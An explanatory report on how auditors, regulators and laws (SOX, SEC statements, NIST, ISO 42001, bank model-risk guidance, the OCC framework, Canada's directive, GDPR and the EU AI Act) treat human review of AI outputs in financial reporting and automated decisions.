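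Even if a model never changes, one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct. If a tool makes a wrong match one time in 20, and its errors are independent, it will pass a single test 95% of the time and get 25 matches in a row right about 28% of the time.

A statistical model, whose scores do repeat, is easier to benchmark, but the auditor needs a new baseline whenever somebody retrains it.

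Companies can make the AI easier to test by fixing the model version and the prompt, where the vendor allows it, and by running a standard set of test cases after every change. They may also choose not to rely on the AI and have people redo the work. The auditor then tests the human check as the control, and it must meet all the requirements of the controller's review. If a person approves the AI's output with no other evidence, the AI still has to be tested.

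### When a failed review becomes a material weakness

Under AS 2201, a deficiency exists when a control's design or operation does not allow staff, in the normal course of their work, to prevent or detect misstatements in time. A material weakness is a deficiency, or a combination of them, that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. A significant deficiency is less severe than a material weakness but still deserves the attention of those who oversee the company's reporting.

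An error by the AI is not in itself a control deficiency. When the tool left out $190,000 of deliveries and the controller found them, her control worked.

Suppose instead that the company gives her only the tool's estimate and its written explanation. She reads both carefully and approves $640,000. The control's design is deficient, because even a careful reading could not reveal deliveries that appear in neither document. If the procedure requires her to compare the estimate with the warehouse list and she skips that step, the design may be sound, but the control has failed in operation. It has also failed in operation if she performs every step but lacks the competence to interpret the differences.

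The next step is to judge severity, which depends on what could have happened as well as what did. The $190,000 omission is below the material amount of $300,000, but uninvoiced deliveries total about $850,000, and the same fault could easily have affected more suppliers. If there is a reasonable possibility, meaning anything more than a remote chance, of a $300,000 error that no other control would catch, the company has a material weakness. That would be true even if the June estimate had happened to be correct.

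Another control may reduce the severity of a failed review. Suppose a payables clerk compares every July invoice above $10,000 with the June estimate before the company publishes its results. The clerk would probably find most large omissions, so the failed review might be a lesser deficiency. A director who glances at total expenses would not help much, because a compensating control must be precise enough to catch a material error.

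Small failures can also combine. Emett and colleagues suggest that companies set acceptable ranges for AI accuracy. If management tolerates errors in 1% of purchases by value, and the company buys $24 million of goods a year, errors that all run in the same direction could reach $240,000. This is close to the material amount even before counting errors elsewhere. A tool can therefore stay within its accuracy target while the company's controls are deficient.

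Emett and colleagues want management to consider faults specific to AI when looking for the cause, including poor prompts, problems with retrieved documents, and model changes that bypassed the company's change controls. The remedy depends on the cause, since retraining the controller would not help if a vendor's update stopped the tool from reading delivery notes.

Management cannot conclude that ICFR is effective if there is even one material weakness. Management must disclose the weakness, and an auditor who reports on ICFR must give an adverse opinion. Management assesses ICFR as of the end of the financial year, so a company that finds a failed review in May can still fix it. The new control must run long enough before year-end for management and the auditor to test it.

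### The SEC staff's statement on AI

On 3 December 2026, the SEC published a statement by its chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, titled "Responsible Use of Super Intelligence in Financial Reporting: The Guiding Principles Still Hold", according to Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Newspapers and business sites abroad covered it the next day.

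"Super intelligence" here means ordinary AI and does not imply that an accounting tool surpasses its users. Earlier in 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to use the term, or "SI", in official communications, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). The law firm Proskauer found the same usage in the SEC's October examination priorities (*A “Super Intelligent” SEC Examination?*, 2026).

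In June 2025 Anita Doutt, then acting deputy chief accountant, named risk assessment and the ability to retrace an algorithm's steps as key safeguards, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Cautions Companies on Risks AI Poses to Financial Reporting* (2025). That December, Hohl wrote in *Statement In Connection With The 2025 AICPA Conference* (2025) that his office was studying how new technology affects companies and auditors to see where standards might need to change.

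In June 2026 his deputy Michal Dusza told a conference that the field was moving too quickly for prescriptive guidance. Ho (2026), in *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*, reports that Dusza expected the office to issue reminders and questions within months. Dusza was concerned about AI inside the services of outside providers, the quality of the data that AI uses, and whether management was keeping up with AI's spread through the company. He observed that traditionally only a small group could change the systems behind financial reports, whereas companies now encourage employees at all levels to experiment with AI. Ho describes COSO's framework and the SEC's existing guidance for management as helpful resources in the meantime.

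Hohl's statement follows that approach. The fullest press account is *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Guandian (观点新媒体). Hohl tells management to govern AI through existing internal-control frameworks. He wants companies to strengthen human review while a system's reliability is unproven. He says they may later reduce the real-time checking of each output but may not remove human oversight, and that management stays responsible for the system's design, deployment, outputs and monitoring. He regards over-reliance on AI tools as a failure of human accountability.

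This suggests that the company in the example might start by having a clerk redo every match. Once the company has evidence that the tool is accurate, the clerk might check only a sample, while a named manager continues to watch the results and control changes. The company would have to show that the evidence justified the move to sampling. Hohl's position, like COSO's, thus allows entries that nobody reads individually.

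Hohl's "over-reliance" also differs from COSO's "AI reliance" in that it is a criticism. COSO's term is neutral and determines how much evidence a company should keep. Nothing in the reported statement forbids a company from relying on AI in COSO's sense if it has ample proof that the tool works.

Hohl also says management cannot pass its responsibility to a technology vendor. The Turkish newspaper Sabah (2026) reports the same point, along with a warning about the "black box" nature of AI systems. If a vendor's update causes the tool to omit deliveries, the company that publishes the accounts is responsible for the misstatement and any control deficiency. Companies often obtain a report from a provider's auditor on the provider's controls, but that report may not establish how accurately an AI model reads a particular customer's documents.

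A staff statement does not amend the SEC's rules, so section 404 and the requirement to use a suitable framework are unchanged. In practice, the statement will probably affect companies through the questions that auditors and SEC staff ask.

### What finance chiefs report

According to Sabah's account of the statement, companies use AI mainly for tasks such as accounting research and document review, although some have begun to build it into closing the books, consolidating subsidiaries' accounts and internal control.

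KPMG's *AI Assurance, Risk, and Governance* (2026) gives a similar picture, based on the audit firm's observations from working with corporate controllers and chief accounting officers. KPMG sells advice on the subject, and it doesn't say how many companies most of its claims are based on.

According to KPMG, concerns about governance and auditability largely keep AI out of journal entries and the core preparation of financial statements. Most finance leaders consider AI manageable when it supports a person's decision, but think AI that performs a control by itself is hard to reconcile with current audit frameworks. They therefore emphasise keeping a human in the loop for almost all uses. Many also set stricter approval and validation requirements for riskier uses, such as recording transactions, than for helping staff draft text.

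KPMG finds that it is "genuinely difficult" to design controls that depend on consistent output when generative AI's output varies. Some early adopters have responded by using AI to write code. For example, a company asks a model once for a program that matches invoices, instead of asking the model to match them every month. People can then test the program, which will give the same result for the same input until somebody changes it. This makes benchmarking possible again, provided the program is correct and its reviewers understand it.

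Unapproved use is harder to deal with. KPMG reports that finance staff adopt AI on their own to save time, and that most finance organisations have no reliable way to find every tool in use. External auditors now ask directly whether AI is used in financial reporting, sometimes in their quarterly confirmation requests.

A human review can come to rely partly on AI without management noticing. If the controller pastes the warehouse list and the estimate into a chatbot and copies its explanation into her review notes, the record may look as thorough as before, but part of the evidence now comes from an AI system that the company has not tested.

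## What do other control and risk standards ask for?

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act applies to public companies. Government agencies, private firms and banks follow other standards, often alongside COSO, and most of these also let the organisation decide how much its people check. The standards differ mainly in who enforces them and what a reviewer should do.

In internal control, "override" usually refers to a fault, such as a director ordering a clerk to ignore an invoice check. Standards on AI use the word for a power that a reviewer should have, which is to reject or reverse the system's output.

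### Federal agencies and IT departments

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, publishes the US government's version of COSO, *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book. It adapts COSO's five components and 17 principles to public bodies. The 2025 revision replaced the 2014 edition starting in fiscal year 2026. Federal executive agencies must follow the Green Book, and state governments, local governments and nonprofits may adopt it, according to AICPA & CIMA, an accountants' association. Under a 1982 act, the head of each agency reports every year on whether the agency's controls meet the standards.

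None of the 17 principles reserves a decision for a person. GAO has long agreed with COSO on automation. In the 2014 edition, it described automated controls as usually more efficient than manual ones and, provided that management controls the technology, generally more reliable.

In the 2025 revision, GAO puts preventive controls first and adds requirements on fraud and improper payments. An agency that pays benefits should therefore check eligibility before the money goes out, because recovering it from people who have already spent it is slow and often fails. Staff could not check millions of payments by hand, so the emphasis on prevention probably favours software.

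An auditor or inspector general would ask for the written design of a control, the name of whoever is responsible for it, and evidence that it operated. If the agency had decided that one of the principles did not apply, the auditor would ask for its written reasons.

COBIT is a voluntary framework for information technology from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists. Companies that use COSO for their accounts often use COBIT for the computer systems behind them. COBIT 2019 predates the spread of generative AI and has no clause on human oversight of it. The nearest equivalent is an objective on business process controls, which covers levels of authority, segregation of duties, error and exception handling, and the ability to trace a transaction to whoever was responsible.

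At the company that ordered the chairs, an auditor working from COBIT would ask who can change the 2% tolerance and what happened to each invoice the system blocked. She would also look for the accountable role, since COBIT assigns one to each practice and does not allow accountability to be shared. But the role is only a job title, such as business process owner, so the company has to name the person who holds it.

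ISACA rates processes on a scale from 0 to 5, according to how well the organisation defines, manages and measures them. A well-documented process for reviewing exceptions could score fairly well even if the clerk approves whatever the software recommends.

### Standards written for AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the international standard for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and procedures that control how an organisation develops or uses AI. No law requires companies to adopt the standard merely because they use AI, but customers can demand it in a contract, and independent certification bodies audit organisations against it.

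Under the standard, an organisation assesses its AI risks, chooses controls to deal with them, and compares its choice with the 38 controls in Annex A. It then writes a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it has adopted or left out and gives the reasons.

None of the 38 controls is devoted to human oversight. The closest ones concern roles and responsibilities for AI, objectives for its responsible use, and monitoring of the system in operation. ISO advises organisations, in its guidance on implementing the controls (Annex B), to determine whether they need meaningful human oversight. Its examples include human reviewers who check the system's outputs and have the authority to override its decisions. Organisations do not have to justify ignoring Annex B guidance in their statement of applicability. A company could therefore be certified even if nobody reviews individual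 outputs, provided its own risk assessment supports that arrangement.

The certification auditor would start with the statement of applicability and check that the controls it lists are in use. If the company lists human reviewers as a control, the auditor would ask who they are, what training they have had and what records they keep. The certificate covers the management system, so a customer cannot tell from it how often the AI is wrong or how many of its errors the reviewers catch.

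The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers people more directly in its AI Risk Management Framework, version 1.0 of which appeared in January 2023. This framework is also voluntary, and NIST does not certify anyone against it. NIST groups the desired outcomes under four functions, and each has something on human roles:

- Govern: the organisation defines who does what when people and AI work together, and who oversees the system.
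- Map: it defines, assesses and documents its processes for human oversight, and does the same for the proficiency of the people who operate the system.
- Measure: experts who did not build the system, or independent assessors, take part in regular assessments.
- Manage: somebody has the responsibility and the means to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system that departs from its intended use. Plans for monitoring the system after launch include ways to appeal and override.

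NIST accepts that some uses of AI, such as video compression, may not require human oversight. Its appendix on how people and AI interact describes arrangements ranging from fully autonomous to fully manual. NIST also warns there that a person and an AI system together can sometimes make more biased decisions than either would alone. Its 2024 companion profile on generative AI lists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, among the risks. In NIST's view, adding a reviewer therefore does not automatically improve decisions, which is why it asks organisations to assess their oversight processes as well as document them.

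No official assessor enforces the NIST framework, so in practice an internal auditor or a large customer checks whether an organization follows it. They would probably ask for the written oversight procedure, the operators' training records, and evidence that someone has tried the shutdown procedure. NIST sets no minimum share of outputs that people must see.

### Effective challenge at banks

Banks were managing the risk of faulty models well before generative AI. If the chair-buying company applies for a loan, its bank may use a statistical model to estimate the chance that the company will not repay. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on such models. The guidance, generally known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, is no longer in force, though people still cite it.

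On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They also withdrew a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering and the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit scoring, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

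The new text keeps the central idea of the 2011 one, "effective challenge", which means critical analysis of a model. The people who do this need expertise, enough independence to remain objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed.

A validator examining the bank's new model for business loans might notice that its data end in 2021, when interest rates were low, so it probably underestimates how many borrowers will default at higher rates. She needs statistical knowledge to notice the problem. She also needs some independence from the analysts who built the model and the lending managers who are waiting for it if she is to report what she found. Her report will have no effect unless she can delay the launch or have the model corrected.

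However, she never sees the chair company's application. Effective challenge concerns the model, and is a different job from a loan officer's approval or refusal of one application. Once the bank has validated the model, SR 26-2 doesn't require anyone to review the model's individual decisions, though binding laws on lending are a separate matter. SR 26-2 focuses human effort on the design and settings that affect every decision, as COSO's 2026 guidance often does.

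The amount of effort depends on the model's "materiality", which has two parts. Exposure is the weight of the model's output in the bank's decisions, which a bank can measure by the size of the portfolio, for example. Purpose is a judgement about what the model is for, and models that help to meet regulatory requirements or to manage financial risk generally rank higher. Either part can make a model material:

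- A model that estimates defaults on $20 billion of mortgages is material through both its exposure and its purpose.
- A model for a $300 million portfolio has little exposure, but it may still be material if the bank uses it to meet a regulatory requirement.
- A model that predicts how much coffee the head office will drink is immaterial on both counts. The bank may do no more than identify it, monitor its performance, and watch for changes that would make it matter.

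The agencies treat a model's materiality separately from its inherent risk, which comes from its complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data. A model's complexity therefore doesn't determine how material it is. The agencies also want banks to consider models together, because models that share an assumption can all fail at once. The guidance sets no fixed tiers, although many banks sort their models into high, medium and low.

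The revision loosened several expectations:

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who validates | Generally people who neither developed nor use the model and have no stake in the result | People with enough independence to be objective; the rigour of the review matters more than the organisation chart |
| How often | A periodic review of every model, at least once a year | Depends on the model's purpose and method, how often it changes, and practical constraints |
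| When staff overrule the model | The bank records the cases and analyses the reasons | The passages on monitoring contain no such instruction |
| Size of bank | No threshold at the OCC or the Federal Reserve; $1 billion in assets at the FDIC, which adopted the guidance in 2017 | Most relevant above $30 billion in assets |

The row on overruling the model is the most relevant to human review. In 2011 the agencies recognised that users of almost any model sometimes ignore, alter or reverse its output, and they wanted banks to learn from these cases. If loan officers reverse 15% of a model's refusals and those borrowers repay as reliably as everyone else, the model is probably too strict. If they default more often, the problem is the officers' judgement. A bank can't tell which unless it records the reversals. SR 26-2 omits the 2011 instruction, but it encourages feedback from users and comparisons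 of the model's output with real results, so a careful bank would still collect this information.

SR 26-2 also has little direct force. The agencies describe it as guidance without enforceable standards, and failure to comply "will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices. An examiner would therefore ask about actual weaknesses and look at the bank's model inventory, its validation reports, the model limitations those reports describe, and what the bank did about them. Internal audit checks whether this work is rigorous but does not normally repeat it.

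### Generative AI at banks

In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy) from SR 26-2 because these technologies are "novel and rapidly evolving". The definition of a model also excludes fixed rules. The guidance therefore does not cover a rule that refuses every loan above a set amount or a chatbot that assesses applications. It does cover statistical credit scores and AI that is neither generative nor agentic.

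Banks still need controls on generative AI despite the exclusion. Under the same footnote, a bank's existing risk management and governance should determine which controls are appropriate. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell interprets this to mean that the general expectations for banks still apply to these tools. The firm also reported that the agencies planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI.

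On 4 November 2026, the OCC went further on its own with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a supervisory framework on AI for its examiners. It covers national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) calls it the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator. Like SR 26-2, it creates no enforceable requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

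The framework is nevertheless more specific than SR 26-2 about the person who reviews an output. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* describes two arrangements. A human in the loop approves an output or action before it takes effect. A human on the loop monitors the system while it acts independently, and can step in. The choice depends on the consequences of the action, the system's autonomy, and whether anyone can undo the result.

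Two actions by the same system can need different oversight if one is harder to reverse. An agent at the bank might place and release holds on payments that look fraudulent. If it wrongly holds a $9,000 transfer, the customer is annoyed, but staff can release the money within the hour. The money may be lost permanently if the agent wrongly releases the transfer. The bank could reasonably let the agent place holds under supervision but require a person to approve each release.

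The OCC also warns against nominal approval. According to the National Law Review, a reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject, modify or halt what the system does. Capacity is the easiest to overlook. If an agent takes 600 actions an hour, its supervisor has six seconds to review each one, and being able to stop the agent is of little use if the supervisor can't tell when to do so.

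The OCC outlines four tiers of AI use to help examiners judge risk. Tier 1, the most critical, covers systems that have significant autonomy and may harm customers or finances. Tier 4, the lowest, covers systems that people fully control and that expose no sensitive data. The tiers do not prescribe how deeply to review each use, and Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the OCC attaches no mandatory scoring formula or fixed controls to them. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's examples place real-time credit decisions in Tier 1 and AI-assisted underwriting in Tier 2.

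This classification is partly circular, because the degree of human oversight helps determine the tier, which then helps determine how much oversight and testing a use should have. A bank could classify its lending tool as "assisted underwriting" because an underwriter approves every recommendation. But if the underwriter approves them all without reading them, the tool is in effect making the credit decisions and belongs closer to Tier 1.

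Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) advises that banks may have to use records of approvals and interventions to substantiate the oversight on which their classification depends. For example, if an underwriter changes 40 out of 1,000 recommendations and notes her reasons, her notes are some evidence that she used her own judgement.

An examiner might also ask for a written purpose for each system that states which actions it may take alone and which require a person. The examiner might also ask for an inventory that links each use to an owner. Mayer Brown reports that the OCC would allow examiners to treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. For example, if the bank authorised its agent only to place holds, releasing a hold would be a failure even if the release was correct.

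Regulators were already asking some of these questions before the framework came out. In October 2026, unnamed sources told Reuters that the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC were asking banks whether humans remained involved in key decisions and how the banks could shut down autonomous systems (Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026).

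### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which uses much of the vocabulary of internal control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four layers. Each company is to run internal controls over its models' capabilities and behaviour, empower an internal team to check that those controls work, engage an independent external auditor or evaluator, and designate an independent board committee to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The arrangement resembles the one for financial reporting, but the auditor has no equivalent of COSO to audit against. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord establishes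 neither a common auditor nor a single testing method, though the companies have promised to meet and develop standards. None of the four layers calls for a person to review individual decisions. The controls are meant to stop a model from hacking into computer systems or helping someone make a weapon, so the accord gives a bank that buys one of these models no guidance on who should check its loan decisions.

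### Four points compared

These standards differ mainly in whether they set requirements for the people who examine the system or for those who check its individual outputs. "No provision" below means that the standard leaves the point to the organisation.

| Standard | Review proportionate to risk | Named accountable person | Reviewer independence | Power to override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green Book (binding on federal executive agencies) | Yes, controls respond to assessed risks | Management assigns responsibilities and holds people to account | Segregation of duties; no provision specific to AI outputs | No provision on overruling software |
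| COBIT 2019 (voluntary) | Yes, but the organisation sets the depth | An accountable role for each practice, without a name | Segregation of duties; no provision specific to AI outputs | Procedures for correcting errors; no provision specific to AI |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary, certifiable) | Yes, through the organisation's own risk assessment | Defined roles; no named person for each decision | Required of internal auditors; no provision for those who check outputs | Suggested in the Annex B guidance |
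| NIST framework (voluntary) | Yes, according to the organisation's risk tolerance | Documented roles, with executives responsible for decisions about risk | For assessments of the system; no provision for those who check outputs | Yes, including deactivation |
| SR 26-2 (guidance, mainly for large banks) | Yes, according to materiality | Individuals responsible for key activities | Yes, for those who challenge the model; no provision for individual decisions | Power to change the model; no provision for individual decisions |
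| OCC framework (a resource for examiners) | Yes, according to consequences, autonomy and reversibility | An owner for each use in the inventory | More independent validation for riskier uses; not among the qualities listed for a reviewer | Yes, to reject, modify or halt |
| White House accord (voluntary) | No provision | A board committee; no named person | External auditor and independent directors; no provision for those who check outputs | No provision |

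## Which laws require a person in the decision?

Few laws explicitly require a person to make a decision. Canada requires this for the two highest levels of automated decisions in its federal government. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from leaving significant decisions about individuals to software alone, with three exceptions. The UK has allowed most such decisions since February 2026, provided the organisation has certain safeguards in place. The EU AI Act will require people to oversee high-risk systems, but will rarely require anyone to confirm a particular result.

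### Canada's four levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers "administrative decisions", meaning those by federal officials that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Granting a permit or refusing a benefit would count. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies to about 97 federal institutions, but not the Canada Revenue Agency.

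The directive defines automation broadly. It covers systems that score an applicant, summarise a file for an officer, or recommend approval or refusal, even when an officer makes the final decision. The technology can be anything from fixed rules to generative AI. But the directive doesn't cover a system that only applies a clear legal requirement, such as a minimum age of 18, because that system doesn't replace anyone's judgement.

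Before launching a system, the department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains the scoring:

1. The department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data (55 points) and about the effects on people and the environment (52) carry the most weight.
2. It answers 41 questions about how it manages those risks, worth up to 77 points.
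3. If it gets at least 80% of the points for managing risks, which means 62 or more, it deducts 15% from its risk score.
4. The result, as a percentage of the maximum risk score, gives the level. Level I runs up to 25%, level II from 26% to 50%, level III from 51% to 75%, and level IV from 76%.

The level determines what the department must do. These are the main requirements in the 2023 edition of the directive:

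| Level | Likely impact | Human part in decisions | Outside review of the system | Staff training | Who approves the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | None required | None | None | No special approval |
| II | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | None required | At least one expert | Documentation on the system | No special approval |
| III | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | Specific points for human intervention; a person makes the final decision | At least one expert | Documentation and courses | The department's deputy head |
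| IV | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | Same as level III | At least two experts | Recurring courses, with proof of completion | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Existing systems were given until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026). *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which cites the 2023 edition, still describes the final human decision as mandatory at the top two levels.

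The 2023 edition doesn't specify what the person making the final decision has to examine. The Government of Canada's consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed that at levels III and IV, people review the system's decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness, with the power to override them. At levels I and II, people would take part in quality assurance and could also override decisions. Departments would have to document overrides and use them to find and correct problems. American bank regulators asked banks to do much the same until they dropped the instruction in 2026.

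### One benefit application at two levels

Suppose a department builds a system to assess applications for a disability benefit of $800 a month. The system scores 95 out of 169 points on the risk questions, or 56%, which puts it at level III. A man applies, and the system assesses him as ineligible. An officer must then make the final decision, and she can disagree with the system.

Suppose instead that the department had consulted more people during the design and improved its audit trails and privacy protections, and so scored 63 out of 77 points for managing risks. The 15% deduction would reduce the system's risk score to about 81 points, or 48%, which would put it at level II. The system could then refuse the same man without anyone looking at his application.

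A wrong refusal would cost him $800 a month in both cases. The better safeguards may make an error less likely or easier to appeal, which is a reason to allow more automation, but they don't make the benefit less important to him. The level also applies to the system as a whole. Level II doesn't require the department to send his case to an officer if it is unusually complicated, although the department may choose to.

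The questionnaire can also understate risk, because the government tells departments that don't know the answer to a question, including one about risk, to select the option with the lowest score. However, departments have to repeat the assessment before launch and publish the results, so outsiders have some chance of noticing a doubtful answer.

The Canadian system does avoid one problem with the American bank regulator's tiers, which depend partly on the amount of human oversight. A system doesn't move from level III to level II just because the department carries out the measures the directive requires at level III. To lower the level, the department needs a new assessment with updated information.

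### What "solely automated" means in the EU

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to companies as well as public bodies. It covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing someone credit online is a standard example. The article protects only individuals, so a company could not use it to challenge the refusal of a business loan.

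An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has given explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

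Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European data protection authorities state in their guidelines on the article that an organisation cannot avoid it by fabricating human involvement, so an employee's click is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) similarly equates a solely automated decision with one that lacks meaningful human intervention.

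Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) sets out tests for whether a person's involvement counts as human intervention in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. One test is whether the person can change the outcome. A prison officer who carries out a judge's decision based on a risk prediction can change neither the prediction nor the decision, so the officer's involvement does not count. Another is whether the person has suitable training. For example, someone reviewing an automated diagnosis should be a health professional in the relevant specialty. The agency also looks for independence and diligence.

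Formal authority to override a system is not enough if people can't use it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data, says it is a mistake to assume that there is no automated decision-making if a human supervises the system (EDPS, 2025). Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* describes one of the EDPS's examples, in which advisers had the authority to override a system's classifications, but heavy workloads, too little training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation often prevented them from doing so.

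Software can also influence a decision before a person makes it. *When is a decision automated* describes a tool that the UK Home Office used between 2015 and 2020 to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. The tool did not refuse anyone, but officers scrutinised applicants more closely if it rated them a higher risk. Canada's directive covers partial automation, so it would apply to a federal tool of this kind. Article 22 would apply only if someone showed that the officers' part in the decision was not meaningful.

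### The SCHUFA case

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled on how Article 22 applies when one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit information agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay and sells the result to banks and other businesses. A woman who was refused a loan after a poor score asked SCHUFA how it had reached that score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the details and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

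The court disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the business that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led a bank to refuse a consumer loan.

The court ruled this way mainly to prevent a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the rules on automated decisions would not require the agency to explain its score, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it. The ruling did not ban credit scores, and it left the German court to determine whether national law provided a valid exception.

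The score can therefore still fall under Article 22 even if a bank employee makes the decision to refuse the loan. The court set no percentage for "strongly". A bank that refuses 98% of applicants below a certain score clearly relies heavily on the score. The agency has a better argument that it only supplied information if the bank's loan officers weigh income, savings and existing debts, and often lend to people with poor scores.

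### The UK's change of approach

The UK kept the GDPR, including Article 22, after leaving the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Profiling means using software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics, as in credit scoring. The government can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

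A UK organisation may now make significant decisions by software alone in most cases, provided that it:

- tells the person about the decision
- lets them make representations
- lets them obtain human intervention
- lets them contest the decision.

Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use special categories of data, such as information on health or ethnic origin. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), most predictions in consumer credit do not use such data, so lenders can automate them by default.

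The change lets a lender answer a simple loan application in seconds without finding an exception that fits, and the UK government's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* lists simpler rules and innovation among the Act's aims. Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill* objected that the bill removed people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement, except where special categories of data are used. A person might now become involved only after an applicant has been refused, and only if the applicant asks. That right may be of little use to applicants who don't know they can ask or who need the money this week.

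*Unequal Uncertainty* also reports criticism that the new rules encourage token human involvement. The four safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions, so an organisation doesn't have to offer them if it adds a reviewer and persuades the regulator that the reviewer's involvement is meaningful. Other data protection duties still apply.

The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), therefore has to decide what counts as a meaningful review. It published draft guidance on the new rules on 31 March 2026, and the law firm Stevens & Bolton considers the ICO's expectations clearer than before. The ICO's audit toolkit, *Human review*, covers whether reviewers have the knowledge, experience, authority and independence to challenge decisions. It identifies two causes of reviews that are not meaningful: automation bias, and systems whose results the reviewer cannot interpret.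 LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, also requires the review to be timely. For example, if a council officer takes three months to reverse a refusal of emergency housing, the reversal comes too late to help the applicant.

### What overseers must be able to do under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to risk. Annex III lists one group of high-risk systems, which includes tools for recruiting, assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. Another group is AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

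Article 14 of the Act is mainly about design. Whoever develops a high-risk system must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
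- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. If a bank bought a credit-scoring system with an excellent override function but forbade its junior underwriters to use it, the bank would fail this duty even though the developer had met its own.

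Neither article generally requires a person to approve each output. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish overseers who correct single outputs in real time from those who watch performance over days or weeks and have the system redesigned or retrained. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one patient's AI-generated report, while a designer looks for a gradual loss of accuracy across thousands of scans. The second kind helps future patients but comes too late for a patient whose scan the system has already misread. Under Article 14, the amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it, so some high-risk uses may need both kinds.

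Gaube and colleagues also argue that overseers need the understanding to recognise a problem and the power to act on it. Giving people responsibility without that power creates an illusion of control. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, criticises both laws for including too little about the quality of oversight and how overseers fit into an organisation's governance.

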